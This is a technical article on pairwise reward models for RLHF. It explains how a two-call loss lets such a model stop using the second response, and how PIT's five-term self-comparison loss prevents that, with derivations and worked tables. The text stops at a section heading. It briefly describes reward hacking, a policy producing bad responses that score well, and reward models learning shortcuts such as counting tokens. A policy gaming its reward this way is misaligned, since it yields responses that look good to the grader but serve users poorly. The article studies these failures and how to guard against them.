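# How reward models that compare two responses learn to ignore one of them, and the self-comparison terms that prevent it

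## Reward models that score one response and reward models that compare two

A reward model is a neural network that grades what a language model writes. Developers need one because a language model in training produces far more responses than people could read. They collect a limited set of human judgments, train the reward model on them, and use it to grade everything else. This process is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into a usable assistant.

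The judgments mostly come as preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt x with two responses: the chosen response w, which an annotator preferred, and the rejected response l. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) uses 64,000 such preferences over summaries of Reddit posts and describes side-by-side comparison as more reliable than rating summaries one at a time.

### Scoring one response

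The usual reward model, which we call a single-response reward model, takes a prompt x and a single response y and outputs a number, r(x, y). From here on we omit the prompt and write r(a) for the score of response a. The difficulty is that a preference pair contains no scores, only the annotator's choice of response w over response l.

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, bridges the gap. It assumes that every response has a single score and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds:

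P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) - r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the better response about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training then looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable, which means minimising, over all preference pairs, the loss

-log sigmoid(r(w) - r(l)).

The softplus function is sp(z) = log(1 + e^z). Since -log sigmoid(u) = log(1 + e^(-u)), the loss is sp(-(r(w) - r(l))). When the two scores are equal, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls to about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 and rises to about 2.13 when the chosen response trails by 2. The slope of sp at z is sigmoid(z), so pairs that the model gets badly wrong produce large gradients, while pairs that it already gets right by a wide margin produce almost none. The loss depends only on the gap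 between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

A developer uses the reward model to train the policy, the language model that is supposed to earn high reward. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The standard objective is the average reward minus a penalty, which is beta times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the model it started from. The divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has drifted. The penalty discourages drift because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that drifts far enough can produce bad responses that score well, a failure known as reward hacking. Many current algorithms sample a group of responses to each prompt and reinforce the ones that score above the group's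 average, so the reward model must score 8 or 16 responses per prompt at every step.

### Comparing two responses

The Bradley-Terry loss uses two responses, but the reward model inside it scores each one separately. A two-response reward model takes the prompt and both responses in one input and outputs R(a, b), a number for how much better the first response, a, is than the second response, b. Researchers call single-response models "pointwise" and two-response models "pairwise", but some authors use these words for the training signal instead. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), for example, is about when a pairwise loss helps, and a pairwise loss can train a model that takes only one response at a time. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) distinguished the two uses of pairs in *LLM-Blender*, where they explained that earlier reward models used pairs in the loss, while theirs also used pairs in the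 input.

Building the input is mostly a matter of concatenation. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, used this template:

```
[CONTEXT] {prompt} [RESPONSE A] {a} [RESPONSE B] {b}
```

When both responses are in the same input, the network's attention layers can relate any word of one to any word of the other, which is impossible when each response goes through the network alone. Two methods can turn the network's final internal state into a verdict. One is to add an output head, a small layer that maps that state to a number. The other is to use the language model's existing vocabulary. Liu and colleagues' model outputs "A" or "B", and they take the probability of "A" as the probability that the first response wins. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, instead ask whether one response is better than another and use the probability of "yes".

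There are two ways to train such a model on preference pairs, and the difference between them matters for what follows.

In the one-call form, the model produces a single output, R(a, b), and sigmoid(R(a, b)) is the predicted probability that a wins, so an output of zero means even odds. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss for a model of this kind built at Meta. It is the ordinary binary classification loss, with the better response randomly assigned to either position. In the notation above, the loss is sp(-R(w, l)) when the chosen response comes first and sp(R(l, w)) when it comes second.

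In the two-call form, the model runs on both orders and the loss subtracts one output from the other:

sp(-(R(w, l) - R(l, w))).

This loss looks like the Bradley-Terry loss with R(w, l) in place of r(w) and R(l, w) in place of r(l). As with Bradley-Terry, adding the same constant to both outputs does not change the loss, so R(a, b) = 0 does not necessarily mean that a and b are equally good.

Running both orders is also common after training, because two-response models are sensitive to position. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model's position encodings and left-to-right attention both treat the two slots differently, and that shuffling the training pairs reduces this asymmetry without removing it. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the pairs during training, then ran both orders when ranking and subtracted one result from the other.

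### Why anyone would want the comparison

Early papers promoted two-response models partly for their accuracy. Zhao and colleagues trained two 11-billion-parameter models on the same human comparisons of summaries. The two-response model matched the annotators on 73.23% of held-out pairs and the single-response model on 71.34%. The gap is small, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the second response, because the single-response model learned to label summaries "Good" or "Bad" and did not use the Bradley-Terry loss. Jiang and colleagues used a two-response model to rank the answers of eleven open models to the same instructions. Its scores had a correlation of 46.98 (out of 100) with ChatGPT's ranking, against 41.13 for the best ranker that scored answers separately. Neither ChatGPT's ranking nor the training labels reflected human preferences, since the labels came from BARTScore, an automatic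 measure of similarity to a reference answer.

Later comparisons also mostly favor the two-response model. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), on generating driving scenes, comes closest to a fair test. Both of its models used the same frozen image network, and the single-response model used the Bradley-Terry loss. The two-response model was 95% accurate on held-out pairs of vehicle images, against 91% for the single-response model. Xu and colleagues report 69.5% for the two-response model against 65.8% for the single-response model on data like their training set, and 74.4% against 70.9% on unfamiliar prompts, but no real difference on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Their figures for the two-response model combine both orders of the responses. On the unfamiliar prompts, one order alone gave 74.4% and the other 70.5%, slightly worse than the single-response model.

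The largest reported gap between the two kinds of model probably has little to do with comparison. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained several 32-billion-parameter models on the same 21,000 preference pairs. A Bradley-Terry model, which scores one response at a time, averaged 71.6 on two benchmarks, and a two-response model that writes a critique before its verdict averaged 77.7. But their own model, which also writes a critique but takes one response at a time, reached 77.1. Most of the six-point gap therefore seems to come from generative judging and its training, and very little from seeing both responses. Adding the second response probably brings a modest and unreliable gain.

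A more principled argument for comparing two responses is that single scores can't express some preferences. Suppose people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. A Bradley-Terry model would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible. A two-response model can represent this cycle because R(a, b), R(b, c) and R(c, a) can all be positive. Zhang and colleagues built a test set of such cycles and found that Bradley-Terry models did no better than guessing, while their own model, which compares responses through vectors instead of single scores, was nearly perfect. The practical benefit depends on how often real annotators' preferences are cyclic, which a test set made of cycles can't show.

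The last motive is to measure how much one response improves on another. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called PIT, for "implicit self-improvement". It trains a model to take a prompt and an existing response and write a better one. The natural reward for this is the size of the improvement, R(y, b), where y is the new response and b is the old one, which PIT calls the reference response. PIT's input contains the prompt, a marker for the candidate, the old response, a marker for the improved version, and the new response, in that order.

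Wang and colleagues gave two reasons for not training an ordinary reward model and using r(y) - r(b). First, earlier work had found that when single scores are high, a higher score does not reliably mean a better response, and good responses are the ones PIT has to improve. Second, they cited Zhao and colleagues' result as evidence that modelling the gap directly is less noisy. The first reason is stronger, because the two-point difference in *SLiC-HF* does little to isolate the effect of modelling the gap directly.

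Xu and colleagues also note that a policy trains on many prompts at once, and a score of 4 on one prompt may not mean the same thing on another. Judging only whether a response is better than another response to the same prompt avoids some of this calibration problem.

### What the comparisons cost

A single-response model needs K calls to score K responses. A two-response model that compares every pair needs K(K-1)/2 calls, and twice as many if it runs both orders. Developers have found several ways around this:

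| Scheme | Calls for K responses | K = 16 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each response alone | K | 16 | 100 |
| Compare every pair, one order | K(K-1)/2 | 120 | 4,950 |
| Compare every pair, both orders | K(K-1) | 240 | 9,900 |
| Compare each response with its neighbour in a circle | K | 16 | 100 |
| Compare each response with one fixed reference, one order | K | 16 | 100 |
| Knockout tournament, one order | K-1 | 15 | 99 |

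*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes a circular scheme for comparing responses. The reward model compares each of 16 responses with the next, and the last with the first, so every response appears once in each position. Zhao and colleagues used a knockout tournament, which finds a winner but leaves most responses unranked.

*Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that in schemes that use less compute, a response's reward depends on which other responses it happens to be compared with. With a fixed reference, the choice of reference also matters. When Xu and colleagues replaced a single sampled reference with the best of thirty samples, the trained policy's overall score rose from 39.2 to 41.7.

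### Which designs are in use now

Both kinds of reward model are common. Song and colleagues say that two-response judges that write out their reasoning are widely adopted, and the lay summary of *IRPM* says that the most accurate judges usually compare answers in pairs. NVIDIA used a two-response judge of this kind, with 235 billion parameters, to train Nemotron 3 Nano, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) went back to comparing all pairs of responses to get a cleaner signal. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a two-response judge that compares each response with a fixed reference on tasks with no checkable answer.

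Other developers use both designs. Nie and colleagues trained one reward model of each kind from the same 70-billion-parameter model. They use the single-response model's scores for reinforcement learning and both models to evaluate the result, partly to guard against reward hacking. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes a small model trained first with single-response rewards and then with rewards for beating a reference answer. Its score on Arena-Hard V2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, rose from 60.2 to 66.6 in the first stage and to 73.8 in the second. Because the stages ran in sequence, these gains don't show which design is better.

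However, comparing responses takes more computation than scoring them one at a time. *Think Before You Score*, a paper on image generation, trains its reward model on preference pairs but uses single-response scores to train the policy, because comparisons are slow with large groups of samples. IRPM does the same for text. Song and colleagues measured 210 seconds per training step with IRPM's judge and 560 with a judge that compares two responses.

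Many of the newer two-response judges are also trained differently from the models of 2023. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) starts from a set-up in which the judge writes a critique, picks the better response, and receives a reward of 1 if its choice matches the annotator's and 0 otherwise. The sp losses above apply to models that output a number, such as PIT's reward model and the two-response models of Nie and colleagues.

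A reward model trained on any of these objectives can learn a shortcut, a rule that fits the training objective without doing the intended task. Liu and colleagues give the example of a dataset where the winning response is longer in 80% of pairs, so a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. Wang and colleagues found a stranger shortcut, in which their two-response model had stopped using the second response.

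## How a two-response model comes to ignore the second response

Wang and colleagues report the failure in an appendix on their choice of loss. Their first training objective raised R(w, l), the score of the chosen response against the rejected one, and lowered R(l, w), the score with the roles reversed. They write that the model found "a shortcut that ignores the third argument". The third argument is the second response, b in R(a, b), because their notation counts the prompt as the first. The model was in effect a single-response reward model, even though its input included both responses.

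Wang and colleagues give no measurements in the appendix. They don't explain how they noticed the collapse, which of their three datasets it happened on, or whether the second response had lost all of its influence or only most of it. The evidence is a single observation by people who had good reason to look closely at their own model. Their report is still easy to believe, because the objective doesn't reward the model for using the second response. The derivations that show this, here and in the rest of the section, are ours, not PIT's.

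Wang and colleagues do not print the first loss, but they describe it as similar to their final, five-term loss without the scores of a response against itself. Only one of the five terms contains no such score, and it is the two-call loss:

sp(-(R(w, l) - R(l, w))).

### Why the collapse costs nothing

Suppose the model ignores its second response, so that R(a, b) = f(a) for some function f. Then R(w, l) is f(w), R(l, w) is f(l), and the loss becomes

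sp(-(f(w) - f(l))).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with f as the score. A collapsed two-response model therefore trains exactly as an ordinary reward model does, and the training run shows no sign of a problem.

Whether ignoring the second response makes the model less accurate depends on the annotators. The two-call loss treats sigmoid(R(a, b) - R(b, a)) as the probability that a beats b, and its average is lowest when that probability matches how often annotators prefer a. If their preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with scores r, a model that ignores the second response can match all of those rates by setting f = r. No model that reads both responses can then get a lower average loss, however large it is and however many preference pairs it trains on.

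The collapse does raise the lowest achievable loss when preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model. If annotators always follow a cycle like the one described earlier, a collapsed model does best by giving all three responses the same score, for a loss of 0.693, while a model that reads both responses can bring the loss close to zero. In a less extreme case, where each response beats the next only 60% of the time, the lowest achievable loss is 0.693 for the collapsed model and 0.673 for the model that reads both, and a difference of 0.02 puts little pressure on the model to learn to compare two long texts.

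### The half of the output that the loss leaves free

The collapse is one case of something more general. Any two-response model is the sum of two parts:

A(a, b) = (R(a, b) - R(b, a))/2

S(a, b) = (R(a, b) + R(b, a))/2

A is the antisymmetric part, which changes sign when the responses swap places, and S is the symmetric part, which stays the same. *Noisy Nonreciprocal Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) applies this standard split to tables of pairwise judgments, where the antisymmetric part holds the ranking and the symmetric part holds variation in the scale the judge used. It warns against discarding the symmetric part before checking whether it is noise or a real effect.

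The two-call loss throws it away at the start. Since R(w, l) - R(l, w) = 2A(w, l), the loss is just

sp(-2A(w, l)),

and S does not appear in it. A developer could add the combined word count of the two responses to every output, and the loss on every pair would stay the same, because the combined count is the same in either order. The constant that the two-call loss leaves undetermined is the simplest example of this freedom.

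For a collapsed model, A(a, b) = (f(a) - f(b))/2 and S(a, b) = (f(a) + f(b))/2. When we add the two, the f(b) terms cancel and only f(a) remains. With the same A and S = 0, the model outputs (f(a) - f(b))/2, a real comparison. With S = -(f(a) + f(b))/2, it outputs -f(b), so it ignores the response it is supposed to judge and scores only the rival. Every blend of these has the same loss too:

R(a, b) = t f(a) - (1 - t) f(b), for any number t.

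The collapse that Wang and colleagues saw is t = 1, and the real comparison is t = 1/2.

This report uses two small models as examples. Model D computes a difference, and Model F uses only the first response, with f(w) = 2 and f(l) = 0.

| | Model D | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| R(w, l) | 1 | 2 |
| R(l, w) | -1 | 0 |
| R(w, w) | 0 | 2 |
| R(l, l) | 0 | 0 |
| A(w, l) | 1 | 1 |
| S(w, l) | 0 | 1 |
| Two-call loss | 0.127 | 0.127 |

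Both models put R(w, l) ahead of R(l, w) by 2, so both have a loss of sp(-2), or 0.127. Wang and colleagues count a pair as correct when R(w, l) is greater than R(l, w), meaning A is positive, so both models also have the same accuracy. More test pairs wouldn't help tell the models apart, because the loss and accuracy on those pairs would also depend only on A.

The models differ when they compare a response with a copy of itself. A(a, a) is always zero, so R(a, a) equals S(a, a), which the loss does not constrain. Model D gives the chosen response 1 against the rejected one and 0 against its own copy, while Model F gives it 2 in both cases. A copy is no improvement, so Model F is useless as PIT's reward even though it ranks the pair correctly.

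### When the loss makes one call per pair

The one-call form uses sigmoid(R(a, b)) directly as the predicted probability. It needs its own analysis, partly because developers such as Nie and colleagues use it and partly because the description of PIT's first objective also fits it.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes a model of this kind and notes that its loss can bias it towards the first position, so its training randomises the order of the responses. If the chosen response always came first, a model could fit the data perfectly by outputting a large constant and ignoring both responses.

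With random order, the model sees each pair either way round with equal probability. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that a preference pair is equivalent to its swapped copy with the label inverted, so we can analyse both orders together. Writing A and S for A(w, l) and S(w, l), the sum of the two losses is

sp(-R(w, l)) + sp(R(l, w)) = sp(-(A + S)) + sp(-(A - S)).

For any fixed A, this sum is smallest at S = 0, so the one-call loss penalizes the symmetric part. Averaged over the two orders, the loss is 0.313 for Model D and 0.410 for Model F.

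This only partly fixes the problem. If we subtract 1 from every output of Model F, then f(w) = 1 and f(l) = -1. Now R(w, l) = 1 and R(l, w) = -1, as in Model D, so the loss is also 0.313. On a single pair, a rule that uses only the first response can always make S zero by giving the two responses opposite scores.

It runs into trouble when the same response appears in several pairs. Take three responses, with a always preferred to b and b always preferred to c. To make S zero on all three pairs, the rule would need f(a) = -f(b), f(b) = -f(c) and f(a) = -f(c), which forces every score to zero. What it can do instead is treat each response as a likely winner or a likely loser. There are six ordered comparisons, and each response comes first in two of them:

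- The best response, a, wins both of its comparisons, so f(a) can be very large and the loss on them approaches zero.
- The worst response, c, loses both, so f(c) can be very negative, again with a loss near zero.
- The middle response, b, wins one and loses one. The best score for it is 0, which costs 0.693 each time.

With three ranked responses, a model that ignores the second response in each pair can reach a mean loss of 2 × 0.693/6, or 0.231, compared with 0.693 for guessing. A model that uses both responses can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The loss from ignoring the second response grows with the number of ranked responses, to 0.318 for four and 0.440 for ten, and approaches 0.5 for very long rankings.

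So the one-call loss penalises the collapse if annotators compare each response with several others, but they usually don't. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, observe that a response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. Wang and colleagues report two summaries per post in their summarisation data. In data like this, every response is either a winner or a loser. A flexible enough rule can give all the winners large positive scores and all the losers large negative ones, and its training loss goes to zero without using the second response.

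A rule that did this by memorising the training set would fail on new pairs, but one that generalises would estimate the chance that a response beats a typical opponent. Sun and colleagues deliberately trained reward models to estimate this chance. They gave a classifier one response at a time, labelled as a winner or a loser, and used its output as the score. In more than 12,000 runs, with another reward model in place of human annotators, they judged each reward model by the quality of the response it picked out of 500. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, although Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

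A two-response model that has collapsed into a classifier of winners and losers may still judge single responses well, so a developer who only checks whether it picks good responses would have no reason to suspect the collapse.

On some data, the second response is redundant even for new pairs. One of PIT's datasets has about 13,000 synthetic examples, each a question with several requirements, such as a particular format. The chosen response meets all of them, while the rejected response meets only some. A model can check whether a response meets every requirement from the prompt and that response alone. With clean labels, a rule that ignores the second response could therefore predict every comparison correctly, and neither form of the loss would penalise it.

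### Why training might settle on the shortcut

We have shown that the collapse can happen, but it is less clear why it would. Under the two-call loss, Model F is tied with Model D and infinitely many other models, including the one that ignores the response it is judging, so something other than the loss must determine which model training produces. Wang and colleagues ran no experiments on this, so everything below is conjecture when applied to PIT.

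On a single pair, a training step on the two-call loss pushes R(w, l) up exactly as hard as it pushes R(l, w) down. If the two outputs were independent parameters, their sum would never change, and S would keep its initial value. In a network, the same weights produce both outputs, so S drifts as a side effect of learning A, in a direction that depends on the network and its input format.

One candidate explanation is that Model F is simpler, because it has to assess only one response, while Model D has to assess two and subtract. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as data compression in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. An ideal learner picks the model that minimizes the bits needed to describe the model plus the extra bits needed to encode the labels because its predictions are imperfect. The extra bits increase with the number of examples, so a complex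 model becomes worthwhile once there is enough data. The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits that also contained a simple but unreliable colour cue and an informative but complicated watermark. The features their networks relied on changed with the amount of data in the order the theory predicted.

The theory gives different predictions for the two losses. Under the two-call loss with Bradley-Terry preferences, Model D encodes the labels no better than Model F, so nothing offsets its extra complexity, even with ten times as many preference pairs. Under the one-call loss, with the three ranked responses from above, reading the second response saves 0.231 nats, or a third of a bit, per comparison. If learning to use the second response added 10,000 bits of complexity, 30,000 comparisons would be enough to offset it.

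Model D may be only slightly more complex, though. It applies the same function f to both responses, and a transformer already applies the same weights at every position, so the only addition might be a way to carry one score forward and subtract it. Any extra complexity would break an exact tie for an ideal learner, but in real training the starting weights could easily matter more than a slight preference for simplicity.

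*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) offers some further support. It proves that randomly initialised transformers are biased towards functions with low sensitivity, meaning functions whose output seldom changes when one input symbol changes. A model that ignores one of its two responses is completely insensitive to a large part of its input. But the same theory predicts that transformers should be effectively unable to learn a function that returns the first symbol of the input, and transformers learned it at practical lengths in the paper's experiments. The bias is therefore weak evidence about how a fine-tuned reward model will behave.

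Neural networks have also long been known to rely on whatever feature is easiest to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares this tendency to the "Principle of Least Effort" in linguistics and gives the example of image classifiers that detect grass instead of cows. In one experiment from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each enough to predict the label perfectly. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the trained network's performance to chance, while scrambling all the complex features had no effect.

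*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. When two features were each right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the one that was larger in the input. If it was 64 times as large, they favored it even when it was right only 85% of the time. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear models. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar explanation for reward models that receive an image but rely on the text, which the paper takes to be the easier source of features.

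The comparison with PIT is imperfect because one feature in these experiments was inherently easier to learn, as a simple pattern or a bigger shape. In a two-response model, the competing features are the quality of the first response and the quality of the second. The same function measures both, so neither is inherently easier to learn. If one has an advantage, it must come from the responses' positions in the input.

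A toy model suggests that even a moderate advantage would matter. Represent each response by a list of features, φ(a) or φ(b), and let the output be linear in both:

R(a, b) = α u·φ(a) + β v·φ(b).

Here u and v are weights that start at zero, and α and β are fixed numbers for how strongly each position reaches the output. Under the two-call loss, each training step changes u by some amount in proportion to α and changes v in the opposite direction in proportion to β. Multiplying by α and β again to get the output, we find that after any number of steps

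R(a, b) = α² q(a) - β² q(b),

where q is the quality score that the model has learned. If the two positions reach the output equally, the result is a clean comparison like Model D. If the first response reaches it three times as strongly, it supplies 90% of the margin between R(w, l) and R(l, w), and at ten times it supplies 99%. This does not conflict with what Hermann and colleagues found for linear models, because in their data one weighting of the features was better than the others. Under the two-call loss every weighting is equally good, so the strength of the connection decides.

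PIT's input format could well create such an advantage, because it puts the judged response last. Reward models usually compute their score from the final token, which here falls at or just after the end of the judged response, while the second response may be hundreds of tokens earlier. PIT's settings allow 512 tokens each for the prompt, the old response and the new one, so in the longest inputs the second response fills the middle third.

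*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) studies how much each input token influences the final position in pretrained language models. The rule that tokens can attend only to earlier tokens shifts influence towards the start of the input. Residual connections, which carry each position's state forward from layer to layer, and common position encodings shift it towards the end. The combined result is often U-shaped, with the least influence in the middle, and closely matches measurements across 30 combinations of models and datasets. Fine-tuning could change this pattern, and a token with less influence is still far from having none.

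A developer could easily test whether position is the cause by training the same model with the two responses exchanged in the template. If it is, the model should now tend to ignore the judged response and output something close to -f(b), with the same loss as before. If simplicity alone is the cause, the model could ignore either response. Wang and colleagues don't report trying this. Shuffling the responses, the usual remedy for position bias, would have no effect under the two-call loss, which already runs every pair in both orders.

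Some evidence suggests that a loss that permits the collapse does not always produce it. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for images and video that reads several responses in one input and gives each a score. With two responses its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, so the model could fit Bradley-Terry preferences just as well by scoring each response on its own text. Yet on average over six benchmarks it beat a version that scored responses separately, by 64.8% to 54.0% with one base model and by 65.1% to 63.0% with another. If the joint model had collapsed completely, some other difference in training would have to explain any gain.

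Such a difference may exist. About a third of the training examples had more than two ranked responses, which the joint model can learn from as a list. The larger gap is also partly due to a weak baseline. The separately scored version scored 54.0%, well below the 59.7% the base model scored when Yang and colleagues only prompted it to judge. With the second base model, joint scoring scored higher on three benchmarks and lower on the other three.

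## How self-comparison terms remove the shortcut

Model D, which compares the two responses, and Model F, which ignores the second, have the same two-call loss, but they give different scores to a response paired with its own copy. Wang and colleagues added such scores, R(w, w) and R(l, l), to the loss "to prevent the degeneration" but did not explain why this should work. The proofs and worked figures in this section are ours.

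### The intended order and the five terms

A copy of a response is exactly as good as the original, so comparing the two should give a score somewhere between a win and a loss. Wang and colleagues write this as an order over the four scores that a preference pair can produce:

R(w, l) ≥ R(w, w) ≈ R(l, l) ≥ R(l, w).

Four scores form six pairs. For five of them the order fixes which score should be higher, and PIT's loss has one term for each:

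sp(-(R(w, l) - R(w, w))) + sp(-(R(w, l) - R(l, l))) + sp(-(R(w, l) - R(l, w))) + sp(-(R(w, w) - R(l, w))) + sp(-(R(l, l) - R(l, w))).

The sixth pair is R(w, w) and R(l, l), which should come out about equal. No term compares them directly.

The middle term is the old two-call loss. Each of the other four holds one response fixed and changes the other. One of them puts R(w, l) above R(w, w). The judged response is w in both scores and only its opponent differs, so a model can satisfy the term only by using the second response and scoring w higher against the weaker opponent. The term that puts R(l, l) above R(l, w) does the same with l as the judged response. If a model ignores the second response, R(w, l) equals R(w, w) and R(l, l) equals R(l, w), so both terms stay at sp(0) = log 2, about 0.693, however well the model scores single responses.

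The terms that train R(w, l) to exceed R(l, l) and R(w, w) to exceed R(l, w) keep the opponent fixed and change the judged response. They penalise the opposite failure, R(a, b) = -f(b), in which the score depends only on the opponent. The two-call loss also permits this failure, though Wang and colleagues don't report seeing it.

Here is the whole loss for the running example, with a third model that outputs -f(b):

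| Term | Response that changes | Model D | Model F | Model that outputs -f(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(w, l) above R(w, w) | second | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.127 |
| R(l, l) above R(l, w) | second | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.127 |
| R(w, l) above R(l, l) | first | 0.313 | 0.127 | 0.693 |
| R(w, w) above R(l, w) | first | 0.313 | 0.127 | 0.693 |
| R(w, l) above R(l, w) | both | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Total | | 1.380 | 1.767 | 1.767 |

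The five-term loss prefers Model D by 0.387 and treats the two one-sided models alike.

The extra terms require more computation. PIT's training procedure runs the reward model on all four combinations of w and l, twice as many as the two-call loss needs.

### How hard the terms push

Let g be the gap f(w) - f(l), which is 2 in the example. Model D's loss is 4 sp(-g/2) + sp(-g), which tends to zero as g grows. Model F's loss is 2 log 2 + 3 sp(-g), which stays above 2 log 2, or about 1.386, however large g gets. Model D's loss is already below 1.386 at g = 2.

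The floor applies to every pair separately. This is the main advantage over the one-call loss, which penalises the collapse only if the same response wins some comparisons and loses others. The five-term loss also works on data like PIT's synthetic set, where a model could pick the winner from the prompt and one response alone. Reading the second response still helps the model score w against l above w against w, even though it doesn't help predict the label.

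However, the pressure is weak when scores are small. For small z, sp(-z) is approximately log 2 - z/2 + z²/8. The five score differences add up to 6A for any model, where A is the antisymmetric part for the pair, so models with the same A have the same loss to first order, 5 log 2 - 3A. If we shrink both example models until A is 0.1, the loss is 3.176 for Model D and 3.181 for Model F.

If the four outputs are equal at the start of training, the terms that push R(w, w) up cancel the terms that push it down, and the same is true of R(l, l). The loss then pushes R(w, l) up and R(l, w) down with equal strength, as the two-call loss does, but three times as strongly. So if the network's starting weights or input format favor the shortcut, the first training steps will still move toward it.

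The correction comes once the scores have separated. At Model F's values, the loss pushes R(w, w) down from 2 and R(l, l) up from 0, each with a force of 0.38, while it pushes R(w, l) up and R(l, w) down, each with a force of 0.74. A model must distinguish the opponents to raise R(w, l) while lowering R(w, w), so training can't settle at Model F if the network can read both responses.

The linear toy model from the previous section gives a sense of how far the correction goes. Under the two-call loss, a first response that reached the output three times as strongly as the second supplied 90% of the margin between R(w, l) and R(l, w), however long training lasted. Now train the same toy on a single pair with the five-term loss. Let x and y be the amounts that the first and second responses contribute to the margin. The loss is

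2 sp(-x) + 2 sp(-y) + sp(-(x + y)).

At first x still grows nine times as fast as y. But the terms in x flatten out once x is large, while the terms in y keep raising y. In the long run both contributions grow like the logarithm of training time, and x - y settles near log 9, or 2.2. When the total margin reaches 10, the first response supplies about 61% of it, and that share falls slowly toward half as training continues.

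Disagreement among annotators also weakens the pressure, because it keeps the best scores small. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under the two-call loss, a model that ignores the second response can then do as well as any other. Under the five-term loss it can't, but the penalty varies a great deal:

| How often annotators prefer the better response | Lowest loss, ignoring the second response | Lowest loss, using both | Difference |
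|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.405 | 3.375 | 0.030 |
| 75% | 3.073 | 2.866 | 0.207 |
| 90% | 2.362 | 1.719 | 0.643 |
| 100% | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |

The self-comparison terms train the network to use the second response mainly through pairs where annotators clearly prefer one response. They have almost no such effect on pairs where annotators barely agree, so they would be unreliable on a dataset made up of such pairs.

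### Why the best symmetric part is a constant

The example compares a few particular models. The general result covers any R, and it follows from the split of R into its antisymmetric part A and its symmetric part S. Write A for A(w, l), and let

d1 = S(w, l) - S(w, w)

d2 = S(w, l) - S(l, l).

Since R(w, l) = S(w, l) + A, R(l, w) = S(w, l) - A and R(a, a) = S(a, a), the difference R(w, l) - R(w, w) is A + d1, and R(w, w) - R(l, w) is A - d1. The terms with R(l, l) work the same way with d2. The loss becomes

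sp(-(A + d1)) + sp(-(A - d1)) + sp(-(A + d2)) + sp(-(A - d2)) + sp(-2A).

The softplus function is strictly convex, which means that its average at two different points is greater than its value at their midpoint. The points -(A + d1) and -(A - d1) have the midpoint -A, so

sp(-(A + d1)) + sp(-(A - d1)) ≥ 2 sp(-A),

with equality only when d1 = 0. The same holds for d2. Whatever A is, then, the loss is lowest when d1 and d2 are both zero, which means that S(w, l), S(w, w) and S(l, l) are all the same number. Noisy labels don't affect the argument. If an annotator picks the other response, A changes sign and d1 and d2 trade places, and the two inequalities still put the minimum at zero.

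In Model F, d1 is -1 and d2 is 1. In Model D both are zero.

If a dataset links the responses to a prompt through a chain of comparisons, S must take the same value c along the whole chain, and the model on those pairs is

R(a, b) = A(a, b) + c.

This also gives R(w, w) = R(l, l). The intended order has these two values approximately equal, but the loss has no separate term for that equality.

The proof compares models with the same A, and it shows where the loss is lowest but not how quickly it rises away from that point. When the margins are large, it rises slowly. For example, suppose a model outputs 5 for R(w, l), 2 for R(w, w), -2 for R(l, l) and -5 for R(l, w). It wrongly gives the chosen response a score of 2 against its own copy, but its loss is only 0.07 higher than that of the correct version (5, 0, 0 and -5). If the labels contain no errors, the loss can approach zero as the margins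 grow, even if an error of this size remains. Developers can therefore expect R(w, w) and R(l, l) to be close relative to the margins, but not necessarily equal.

Economists and statisticians who model human choices have run into the same problem. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) fits a matrix whose entries describe how the presence of one option affects the appeal of another. When the data contain only choices between two options, any symmetric matrix can be added to this one without changing the predicted choices. That symmetric matrix is the counterpart of S. The paper penalizes the squared entries, which makes the undetermined part zero. Applied directly to R(w, l) and R(l, w), such a penalty would be lower for Model D, whose squared outputs sum to 2, than for Model F, whose squared outputs sum to 4. Neural network training usually penalizes the squared weights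 instead of the outputs, which does not guarantee that the undetermined part becomes zero.

### The constant that remains

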